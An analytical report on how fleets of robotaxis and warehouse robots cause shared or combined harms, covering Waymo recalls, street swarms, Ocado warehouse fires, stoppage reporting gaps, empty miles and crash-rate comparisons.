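It is not known whether the cars near Burlingame followed one another. A car's software may treat a moving vehicle ahead as a sign that the lane is open, so the first car's mistake could have led the other two in. The harm would then be a combined effect. If each car instead misread the cones by itself, the mistake was a common-cause error, and a lone car would have made it too. Better cone recognition would help in either case. If the cars were following each other, Waymo could also stop them from treating another Waymo as evidence that a lane is safe.

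### Two cars and one tow truck

An older case shows a shared error more clearly. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

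The two cars had the same fault in how they predicted movement. The direction a vehicle faces is normally a good clue to where it will go next, but this pickup kept facing one way while moving another. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's incorrect prediction of the pickup's path to this persistent mismatch.

Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, but that description fits only the first collision. By early 2024 the company's cars had driven a little over 10 million miles without a human driver, so the two collisions amount to about one per 5 million miles. If all 444 cars had driven at 20 miles per hour for the eight minutes after the first collision, they would have covered about 1,200 miles in total. If the collisions were independent, the chance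 of another in that time would have been about 1 in 4,000. The actual chance was far higher because the badly towed pickup was still on the road, and any Waymo car that came up behind it was likely to make the same error.

### Independent and shared failures

The same point applies to the earlier example of 1,000 cars that each fail on one day in a thousand. The average is one failure a day whether the cars fail independently or through one shared trigger, but with a shared trigger all 1,000 cars fail on the same day.

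If the cars fail independently, the daily number stays close to that average. About 37 per cent of days have no failure, another 37 per cent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more, mostly two or three. The probability of exactly *k* failures is

C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000 − *k*),

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cars out of 1,000. For *k* = 100 this comes to about 3 in 10^161. A hundred failures at once will never happen by coincidence.

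Variance measures how far the daily number of stopped cars typically is from its average. It rises from about 1 to about 1,000 if one shared trigger stops all 1,000 cars together.

A shared trigger is also harder to find by testing. If a company runs all 1,000 cars for one day, it has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one independent failure. Its chance of seeing the shared failure is only 1 in 1,000, because the cars all fail together and so count as one trial. The company has to test for more days, or guess what the trigger might be and stage it.

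Most real triggers lie between these extremes. The Wuhan stoppage was closer to the second, since at least 100 cars stopped in one evening. A misread closure affects only the cars that reach it before someone intervenes. Near Burlingame there were three, but the number depends on how many robotaxis use the road. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 vehicles and its traffic on Highway 101 grows in proportion, the same closure would affect about 13 cars, even though the software would be no worse.

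### One correction for every car

Shared software also lets a robotaxi company send a correction to every car, whereas a lesson learned by one human driver doesn't reach the others. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the Phoenix collisions involving a crookedly towed pickup and had finished by 12 January 2024.

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars in the United States stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. Drivers there must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road.

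Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room. The feature was meant to reduce one external effect, the obstruction of buses, but combined with the new predictions it created a more dangerous one.

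The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known violation occurred on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and it reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The speed of the correction supports the case for shared software, but the update apparently did not work well enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

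Even if most of the violations came after the update, it may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car received the correction, while the inquiry opened a year later. If the count runs up to the opening of the inquiry, equal numbers of violations before and after the correction would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by nearly four-fifths, even leaving out the summer holidays. The fleet also grew over the year, so the rate per car would have fallen further. Some of the later violations may also have had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed. The date and cause of each violation would settle this, but for now the best reading is that the correction reached every car and fixed the problem in only some of the situations that cars meet.

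A fleet-wide update can also spread a new fault, which is how the school-bus fault reached the cars. Companies limit this risk by sending a release to a few cars first, but the first known school-bus violation came only after the release was in wide use. The first cars to get the release may have encountered too few school buses to reveal the fault, especially since it came out close to the start of the school year.

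Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerned a car that had followed the directions of an officer controlling traffic at an intersection. Something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal reports that Waymo had completed an update by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. As in the earlier cases, the fix came quickly, but it is not yet clear whether it works.

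Restricting where the cars may go is a cruder correction than repairing their software, but a more dependable one. A car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. Rivers compares the withdrawal from freeways with the interim remedy in an earlier recall over flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault in that recall, in which a car on a faster road might slow down for an impassable flooded lane but fail to stop. A storm can put the same hazard in front of many cars at once, so there are good reasons to restrict the whole fleet first and repair the software later. However, passengers then lose the service even in places where nothing has gone wrong. In November, riders in Miami and Austin lost their freeway trips after incidents in California.

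### Cars that choose the same place

A group of robotaxis can also cause trouble when each car correctly follows a sensible rule. In the autumn of 2021, residents of a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco complained that Waymo test cars, which still had a person at the wheel, kept driving in, turning round and leaving again. One resident counted up to 50 on some days. Waymo explained that the next cross street, Lake Street, had signs restricting through traffic, so a car heading north on 15th Avenue had to turn back.

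Any driver would have had to obey those signs, but people who know a neighbourhood learn to avoid a route that ends in a three-point turn, and different drivers choose different detours. The Waymo cars shared a map and a way of choosing routes, so they kept arriving at the same place. The effect was cumulative, since half as many cars would have made about half as many turns.

In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park, sometimes at four in the morning, and woke people in the surrounding flats. The company had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This was useful in the street, where the other vehicle usually had a human driver who could hear the horn and brake. In the car park, dozens of Waymo cars were reversing in and out of spaces and setting off each other's horns. Waymo said it had not expected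 this to happen so often in its own car parks, and changed the software.

The honking arose from the cars' effect on each other, because a Waymo car alone in the car park would have had nothing to honk at. Honking of this kind can grow faster than the number of cars. Ten cars form 45 pairs that could come too close to each other, while 30 cars form 435. Cars at opposite ends of the car park never meet, so the real increase was smaller, but three times as many cars in the same space could still produce well over three times as much honking. A road test of one Waymo car among human drivers would not have revealed the problem.

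Dispatch software can also send many cars to the same place. In 2025, pranksters in San Francisco arranged for about 50 people to order a Waymo at the same moment to one dead-end street. The software worked as designed, sending a car for each valid order, although CarScoops wrote in a headline that the pranksters had "tricked" Waymo's AI. The organizer said that nobody got in and that Waymo eventually stopped offering rides in the surrounding blocks until the next morning.

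If a dispatcher scores each trip separately, for example by how soon the car can reach the customer, the score leaves out how much each additional car delays the others and so doesn't limit how many cars are sent. Suppose the cars can leave the dead end only one at a time and each needs a minute to turn round. With ten cars, the last one gets out after ten minutes, and their exit times add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 minutes. With 50 cars, the total is 1,275 minutes, so five times as many cars cause about 23 times as much delay. Residents who want to drive out have to wait as well.

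Robotaxis can fill a street without a prank. *Fleet of Waymos line up on South Florida street overnight* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a row of Waymo cars lined up on a residential street in the Miami area early on Monday 7 December 2026, and that the company apologized. Residents said there were about 20 cars and that they had trapped one homeowner, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Swarm Miami-Dade Neighborhood During Art Week, Blocking Residents* (Focal News, 2026). Wilkins mentions a similar swarm in a suburb of Atlanta.

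The Miami reports do not establish why the cars ended up on that street. The city had just held its annual art week, so the dispatcher may have sent extra cars to the area and left them waiting there when demand fell overnight. If so, each car may have found a legal place to wait, and the trouble may have come from the number of cars.

The dispatcher could easily enforce a limit on how many cars may wait on one street, because it already has every car's position, but the limit would help some residents more than others. With a limit of four, the trapped homeowner in Miami could probably have driven out, but the other 16 cars would have had to wait on nearby streets.

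## Incident reports: fires and spills in robot warehouses

In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Central software plans every robot's route in an Ocado warehouse, so collisions between robots should be preventable.

### How the grid is meant to prevent collisions

Erith has two grids, one for chilled food and one for room-temperature food. Each is the size of three football pitches and has more than 1,700 battery-powered robots running above crates stacked up to 21 deep, according to *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia. The robots pass each other at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres between them.

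The control system reserves squares for each robot in advance, and the robot reports each one free as it leaves. The system exchanges messages with each robot ten times a second, so a robot moving at 8 metres per second travels 80 centimetres between messages. A last-moment warning could easily come too late, so safety depends mainly on the reserved squares being empty.

Ingenia wrote that this method "ensures robots don't collide", even when one breaks down. That is true only if every robot is where it last reported and can stop within the squares cleared for it. If a robot skids beyond its cleared squares or reports a square free too early, another can hit it while correctly following its own clearance.

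Such failures can be extremely rare per kilometre and still happen in a large fleet. Suppose robots collided only once in every 100 million kilometres. Erith's robots can cover 180,000 kilometres on a busy day, so at that pace the site would have a collision about every year and a half. Ocado's whole fleet of more than 17,000 robots now travels about 153 million kilometres a year, according to Ocado Group (2026). At the same hypothetical rate, it would have about three collisions every two years.

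### Erith, July 2021

The fire brigade received the call at 12:42 on Friday 16 July. About 800 staff left the building before the first crews arrived, and nobody reported an injury. Fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended, and they brought the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021).

The explanation comes from Ocado. The company first said that the fire "appears to have been caused" by a collision of three robots, in a statement quoted by the trade magazine Logistics Manager. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gave the collision as the definite cause. The fire brigade was still investigating when it last updated its notice, on the morning after the fire. Ocado's account is believable because the company sells this system to other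 grocers and had little to gain from blaming its own robots. But Ocado did not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire, most likely by damaging a battery.

The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. If Ocado means one of the two grids, that is at most about 200 square metres. Crews still needed more than 13 hours to control the fire because it was deep in the stacks. The Grocer reports that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or diverted them to other sites. Erith was handling around 150,000 orders a week, some of them for the supermarket chain Morrisons. The cancelled orders were a failure at the robots' own task, whereas the evacuation and the danger to firefighters were external effects.

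The Erith fire was a joint effect of the robots, specifically a combined effect, because a collision between robots takes at least two. A single fault may still have started it, for example if one robot's wheels jammed and the other two ran into it. In that case, Ocado could prevent a repeat with more reliable wheels or larger gaps between robots. If the control software instead cleared two robots for the same square, better wheels would not help.

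### Andover, February 2019

Two and a half years earlier, a fire that began at a robot's charger destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. The best account is Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), whose reviewers had Ocado's camera footage of the fire starting and growing.

At 1:41 am on 5 February, an electrical arc set fire to the plastic lid of a robot that was charging, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The building's air-sampling system did not detect the fire. An engineer saw the flames at 2:15, and staff tried to put them out without calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes. Staff turned the sprinklers back on and called for help only when they realized the fire was still burning.

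Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service puts the delay between ignition and the call for help at 60 minutes. Insurance Journal (2019) gives the time of the call as 2:34, which would make the delay 53 minutes.

The fire service also found that the fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off, and it considers the shut-off a significant reason the sprinklers failed. The trade site IFSEC Global quoted a different account from the Business Sprinkler Alliance, which promotes sprinklers. The Alliance understood that the sprinklers and firefighters had initially contained the fire, and that it escalated only late on Wednesday afternoon, more than a day later. Both accounts could be right if the fire spread deep into the crates during those five minutes and smouldered there. But if crews had more than a day to put it out and could not reach it, the building's layout was at least as much to blame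 as the shut-off.

Each grid at Andover was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and was not designed for people to enter. There were no aisles between the crates and no openings high in the walls, so firefighters cut holes in the roof to reach the fire. They tried hoses, foam and a very high-pressure water lance, but none worked, and the fire lasted four days.

A container on the roof held three tons of ammonia for refrigeration and was at risk of exploding. The authorities set up a 500-metre cordon and evacuated nearly 100 residents, according to FIRE magazine's *Robot wars*. More than 300 firefighters were there at the peak, and four went to hospital for checks after breathing smoke. Ocado put the cost of the fire at £110 million, according to Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire*.

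The Andover fire began with a single fault, and the dense layout made it much worse. The charger could have set the lid and then the crates on fire even if it had served the only robot on the grid. Automation contributed because a warehouse without aisles is practical only when robots fetch the goods, but the robots did not start the fire by acting together. The hazard was partly foreseen. Andy Bowers, the fire service's deputy chief, told FIRE magazine that the service's officers had visited the warehouse when it was built and raised concerns about fighting a fire there.

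Ocado later removed the lids from its robots, which it said had served no practical purpose. It also added smoke detectors and planned heat sensors for the room-temperature grids. It said it had used that type of charger only at Andover. Ocado Group credits measures from its 2019 safety review with containing the fire at Erith. This is plausible, but the Erith fire also broke out in the middle of a working day, and staff followed the emergency procedure. Two fires are too few to separate the effect of the new equipment from the effect of how people responded.

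### Did the Andover robots keep moving?

In the week of the fire, The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reported that crews had to dodge robots in the smoke. Some firefighters said the robots kept moving by themselves while crews fought the fire. Ocado said the alarm had immobilized the robots, according to IFSEC Global.

Neither Hampshire's July report nor its September follow-up, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019), mentions moving robots. The reviewers had body-worn camera recordings as well as Ocado's footage, so they could probably have checked whether robots drove at firefighters. The omission is some evidence against the story, because this would have been an obvious lesson to pass on to other fire services. However, the July report deals with why the fire grew, and the September one mostly summarizes how agencies responded, so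 either could have left it out even if it happened.

Ocado's answer is also incomplete, because the automatic detection system missed the fire and so its alarm cannot have stopped the robots in the first half-hour. A later alarm may have stopped them before the crews arrived. If the robots did keep moving, their movement was an external effect of the fleet on the firefighters, though still not the cause of the fire. The remedy would be a stop command that firefighters can give themselves and that does not depend on the fire detectors.

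The Hampshire reports do not describe a burning robot travelling along the grid and setting others alight. FIRE magazine had speculated before the reports came out that this might have happened, which would have made the spread of the fire a joint effect.

### Bear repellent in New Jersey, December 2018

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent burst on the third floor of an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. The can held nine ounces of concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and another 30 received treatment at the scene. John Nalbone, a township spokesman, gave these figures and said the official investigation had found that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" the can (Youn, 2018, *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*).

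Amazon later said that the can had come out of its packaging and may have discharged when it pressed against safety fencing, according to Gizmodo's *After Bear Repellent Incident, Amazon Plans to Store Some Hazardous Products*. This account is compatible with the earlier one if a machine pushed the can against the fence. The federal workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), opened its own investigation. Nieto-Munoz (2018), in *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical*, expected it to take up to six months.

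Neither version suggests that the robots' joint action contributed. The township blamed one machine, and Amazon's account involves only a loose can and a fence. The number of people hurt depended on how many were breathing the same air, so it isn't evidence that several robots were involved.

An earlier incident is a clearer example of a robot bursting a can. In 2015 a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse near Haslet, Texas, according to public records that Wired found and Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first* summarizes. The summary mentions only that robot, though another could have shaken the can off a shelf it was carrying.

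After the Robbinsville release, Amazon moved bear repellent into a stricter safety class, meant for new warehouses with special sprinklers and training. This remedy works whether a robot, a fence or a person breaks the can. It also removes the hazard from ordinary warehouses, so Amazon doesn't have to predict every way a can might be damaged there.

### Fires since 2024

In June 2026 a fire destroyed a million-square-foot medical-supply warehouse in Tracy, California. Firefighters found that the sprinklers did not work and the hydrants had low pressure, according to FireRescue1's *Failed water systems hamper response to massive Calif. medical warehouse fire* (2026). Warehouse Automation's *Massive Medline Automated Facility Burns Down in California* appears to describe the same building, an automated site of the supplier Medline. The failed water supply would have made any fire there worse.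 Like Andover, Tracy is a warning about firefighting in automated buildings, but it is not a known case of harm caused by robots.

A fire can also help ruin the company that makes the robots. Attabotics, which built dense robotic storage systems, filed for bankruptcy in 2025. The research firm Interact Analysis counts a fire at a warehouse of Canadian Tire, one of Attabotics' largest clients, among the defining events in the company's downfall, according to Robotics 24/7's *Warehouse automation companies address fire-risk concerns*. The same article suggests that robots and other machinery may be contributing to a rise in American warehouse fires. But it also says that warehouse fires are becoming less common in Europe, where companies are automating at a similar pace, so robots alone cannot explain the American trend.

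### Why so few cases become public

Warehouses are private premises, so when two robots bump into each other or stand still for ten minutes, usually only the operator's staff find out. The cases above became public because someone called the fire brigade or an ambulance. Robotaxi stoppages are more visible, because drivers and pedestrians can film a car blocking a street, and in California the operator has to report the longer ones.

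Injury records do not reliably show whether a robot was involved. American employers keep a log of work injuries for OSHA, describing each injury and the object or substance that caused it, but the log has no field for robot involvement. An employer could correctly list the repellent as the cause of the Robbinsville workers' injuries without mentioning a machine. Fires like those at Erith and Andover would not appear in the log if they injured no employees.

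Some injuries are also missing from the logs. After an inspection that began in 2015, OSHA cited the Robbinsville warehouse for failing to record 26 injuries and illnesses. OSHA (2022) announced further record-keeping citations at six Amazon sites. Comparing statistics for whole warehouses with and without robots can partly make up for the missing field, but not for unrecorded injuries.

The public cases therefore cannot show whether robots cause more trouble in warehouses or on streets. Street incidents look frequent and mostly minor, and warehouse incidents look rare and severe. They would look this way even if minor incidents were equally common in both places, because minor warehouse incidents stay private.

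Operators could correct much of this. Each Ocado robot produces about a gigabyte of data a day, and Ingenia reports that engineers can replay a site's recorded operations to find out what went wrong. Ocado can therefore probably tell why the three robots at Erith collided and how many other collisions ended without a fire.

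## Official counts: how often fleets disrupt streets

Incident reports show that robotaxis can block an ambulance, but a city deciding how many robotaxis to accept also needs to know how often this happens. Calculating that rate requires a count of disruptions and a count of trips or miles. In California, the trip and mile counts are public. The state also collects data on stoppages, but Waymo, which runs by far the most robotaxis there, keeps its stoppage data confidential.

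### What each record counts

Companies must report a crash to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, if it causes injury or property damage and the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, according to CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A typical entry, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a collision in Palo Alto in February 2026 between an SUV and a Waymo car standing at a red light, with no reported injuries. A robotaxi that blocks a fire station without hitting anything produces no crash report. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data.

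In July 2026, NHTSA demanded urgent fixes from self-driving companies after documenting several cases of cars blocking ambulances and fire engines or driving into emergency scenes, according to OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026). These cases do not establish how often such disruptions happen.

The CPUC's quarterly reports long had the same gap. They covered collisions, traffic citations and passenger stops more than 18 inches from the kerb, but not stoppages. In the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The CPUC then let Waymo start commercial service in San Francisco with no limit on fleet size. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, asked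 for a rehearing, partly because the approval did not require Waymo to report such incidents.

The CPUC closed much of the gap in November 2024 with new reporting rules. The companies wanted to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve in person, while San Francisco saw value in a record of every call for remote assistance. The CPUC chose a rule between the two. A company must describe each stoppage of two minutes or more individually, and must give monthly fleet totals and averages for those of 30 seconds or more. For each longer stop, the company must report how long it lasted, when staff arrived, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus, a fire station or the path of an emergency vehicle with its siren on.

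The completed forms would therefore show how many emergency vehicles each fleet obstructed, and for how long. They still would not record a car that hesitates at an intersection for a minute and then leaves by itself, or 50 cars that each turn around in the same dead end. The public also cannot read most of the forms. According to Platform Aeronaut, a website that tabulates the filings, Waymo's public file of individual stoppages has only one row for each quarter from early 2025 to mid-2026, presumably a placeholder for redacted data. San Francisco has no access to the full version either, although the stoppages happen on its streets.

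The state's Department of Motor Vehicles may become another source of data. It revised its rules in April 2026, and a hearing paper from the California Assembly (2026) lists the department's role in collecting operating data as one of the main changes.

### Stoppages, retrievals and blocked emergency vehicles

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does make its stoppage file public. Platform Aeronaut counts 935 rows in it for driverless cars from April to June 2026. If each row is one stoppage of at least two minutes, there was one for every 39 of the 36,451 trips Zoox completed that quarter. The cars drove at most about 197,000 miles in service, so they would have stalled at least once every 211 miles on average. Some of these stops must have happened between trips, so fewer than one passenger in 39 sat through one.

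Zoox was still running a small pilot, and Waymo's more experienced fleet probably stalls much less. At Zoox's rate, Waymo would have had about 108,000 stoppages in California in the same quarter, or nearly 1,200 a day. Waymo's true number is secret, so the public can't tell how far the 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 exceeded an ordinary day's. The public can't make that comparison for retrievals either, because Waymo has published no figure for normal conditions.

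*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combined calls to the emergency line and to 311, the city's general helpline, with reports from fire commanders and transit drivers. After merging duplicates, it counted six reported incidents on Saturday 13 December 2025 and 42 between 2 pm and midnight a week later, during the blackout. Waymo was completing about 40,000 trips a day in California that month. If half of them were in the San Francisco area, six incidents amount to one report for every 3,000 to 4,000 trips. This rate is based on a single Saturday, but no better public figure exists for an ordinary day.

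Such reports also miss most stoppages. On the day of the blackout, there was one report for every 38 stoppages Waymo logged. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars, and many of the stoppages may have bothered nobody, so the number of real disruptions probably lies between the two counts. SFMTA says its staff put their core duties ahead of writing reports, but it still has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved stalled robotaxis. Waymo told the CPUC it knew of two. The city's emergency director therefore seems to have been right that her colleagues had moved more cars than Waymo thought.

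The blackout again provides the only usable rate for blocked emergency responses. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am that day and linked three of them, or about one in 270, to obstruction by a Waymo car. That day was extreme, and the three include only cases that appear in dispatch records.

It is also hard to tell whether the rate of disruption falls as fleets grow. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts complaints about Waymo at 13.0 per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, down from 15.0 in the quarter before. The number of complaints still rose from about 400 to about 490 because Waymo made more trips. These complaints range from blocked lanes to poor customer service, so the lower rate may only mean that passengers were happier. Collisions rose from 6.2 to 7.1 per 100,000 trips over the same period, a difference small enough to be due to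 chance. The public doesn't have Waymo's data on the trend in stoppages themselves.

Even a falling rate per trip would be only partly reassuring, because residents notice how many cars block their street in a month, regardless of how many trips the fleet completes elsewhere.

### CNN's investigation

With so little official data, journalists have collected their own. The largest collection appears to come from a CNN investigation, which *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized in June. CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, drove into flooded streets, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews.

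Many of the complaints came from San Francisco, where residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. Officials there told CNN that police officers are often called out to stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff also ask police to check on passengers who do not get out at the end of a ride, some of whom turn out to be drunk and asleep. These checks take up officers' time even when the car has driven without fault, because there is no driver to wake the passenger.

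Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. The first point is true but is weaker evidence than it seems, because Waymo counts all of its rides, whereas CNN could count only the incidents that somebody had written down or filmed. The blackout suggests that recorded incidents can fall far short of the actual number. The hundreds of incidents CNN counted don't establish a rate either, and some of them are one person's account of a near miss. Arizona's legislators proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, which would have helped, but the bill failed.

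### Miles without a passenger

Some effects never appear in incident logs because nothing goes wrong. The best measured of these is empty driving, which companies report in the same CPUC filings. They divide their miles into those driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger.

Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for only 54 per cent of those miles. The share began at 36 per cent and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. As the fleet became denser, cars drove shorter distances to each pickup, but the miles they drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

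Later filings suggest a little more progress. These totals come from Platform Aeronaut's table of monthly figures, and the 2026 row omits a few redacted values.

| April to June | Trips | Miles | Miles without a passenger | Share without a passenger | Empty miles per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.4 million | 2.6 million | 1.4 million | 54% | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 2.2 million | 13.7 million | 6.2 million | 45% | 2.8 |
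| 2026 | 4.2 million | 28.1 million | 11.6 million | 41% | 2.7 |

The number of empty miles Waymo's cars drive in California, which is what other road users encounter, nearly doubled in a year, while the empty share of total miles fell. Waymo's answer to critics, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026), is that its empty driving there is "decreasing over time", which is correct only for the share.

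How much traffic this adds depends on how the passengers would have travelled otherwise. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft also cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger, so a ride that moves from Uber to Waymo changes little. If the passenger would have driven a private car, each mile of the ride adds about 0.7 empty miles. If the passenger would have taken a bus that runs anyway, all 1.7 miles are extra traffic. The filings do not record which case is typical.

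Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much robotaxis slow traffic in any American city. The effect across a whole region must so far be slight, since from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's driverless cars drove about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same places. The fleet has grown many times over since then, but any slowing would still be easiest to detect in the few dense districts where the cars gather. Open Plans, the campaign group whose report Waymo was answering, wants cities to explore a charge per mile driven. Charging for empty miles in particular would give companies a reason to park waiting cars, which would then need parking spaces.

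### Kerbs, buses and charging yards

Data on kerb use may exist, but nobody has done much with it. Waymo's public file of incidents and complaints for April to June 2026 has about 4.9 million rows, more than one per trip. Most may record passengers getting in or out more than 18 inches from the kerb, which the CPUC classes as an incident, but the row counts alone are not enough to confirm this. Stopping in the road instead of at the kerb may save the passenger a few seconds, but a bus or cyclist then has to go round the car. CNN's investigation covers a lawsuit by a cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision with Waymo cars that were blocking a cycle lane.

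The most reliable figures for public transport again come from the blackout. In seven of the 42 incidents SFMTA recorded, a stalled Waymo car blocked a city bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. Controllers heard of other cases that nobody recorded. There seems to be no comparable count of small everyday delays, or of people who have switched from buses to robotaxis.

Noise at charging yards is the least measured of all. Residents beside Waymo's yards in Santa Monica, next to Los Angeles, have complained of reversing beepers and flashing lights through the night, but no sound measurements from the yards appear to be public. Charging records give an idea of the traffic. Waymo reported about 566,000 charging sessions at 324 chargers in California from April to June 2026, up from 238,000 sessions a year earlier. That is an average of about 19 sessions per charger per day. At that rate, a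 yard with 20 chargers would have a car arriving about every four minutes around the clock, and another leaving just as often.

### Crash rates against human drivers

The records look much better for Waymo on crashes. The most useful independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that only 22 per cent of these were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver in 64 of those more serious crashes, over about 50 million miles.

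Per mile, this is 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, the city with the best evidence of disruption. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but Waymo had driven very little there.

The sample has only 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the overall reduction anywhere between about 59 and 75 per cent. The researchers' decisions about which crashes to count matter more. If they had used a looser standard and counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 36 per cent. However, people don't report about half of all crashes to the police, including some that a reasonable person would report, so the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller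 than it is.

Another objection is that the human average includes driving unlike Waymo's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, deals with this more carefully. It matches the benchmark to vehicle type, road type and location, and compares eleven kinds of crash separately. It is not independent of the company, but the two studies complement each other.

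Streetsblog California accepts the result but calls the human driver a "way-too-low" bar. Koopman, the safety engineer, considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will take years to know the net effect at scale. He has a point about scale, because the insurers' data end in 2024, before most of the fleet's growth, and 50 million miles are too few to compare deaths. Even so, an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The result can't be assumed to hold for other companies. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the rest.

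### Why the two cannot be netted

A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer things but block more streets. The crash statistics record only collisions, so they show the benefit of stopping but not the obstruction it causes.

Empty miles offset part of Waymo's safety advantage. David Zipper, who writes on transport policy, argues in Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026) that they "seem to counteract the safety claims". A private car always has someone in it, while 41 per cent of Waymo's miles now carry nobody. Waymo has 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than private cars, but only about 46 per cent fewer per mile travelled with a passenger. For injury crashes, the reduction falls from 81 per cent to about 68 per cent. Zipper's argument is stronger for San Francisco, where Waymo has about a tenth more crashes per passenger mile than private cars if the empty share there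 is like the state's. The insurers give no separate figure for injuries in that city.

Blocked ambulances are harder to compare with crashes. At the human crash rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 200 crashes instead of 64, so Waymo's cars avoided around 136. Weighing the avoided crashes against delayed emergency calls would require the number of delays over the same miles and the harm each one did. Waymo has not released the number of delays, and the harm may be unknowable. San Francisco's filing lists the worst ambulance delay on 20 December as 40 minutes but does not include what happened to the patient.

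A single average would describe the risk poorly, because the crashes that fleets avoid are spread over years of driving, while much of the disruption can come in one evening.

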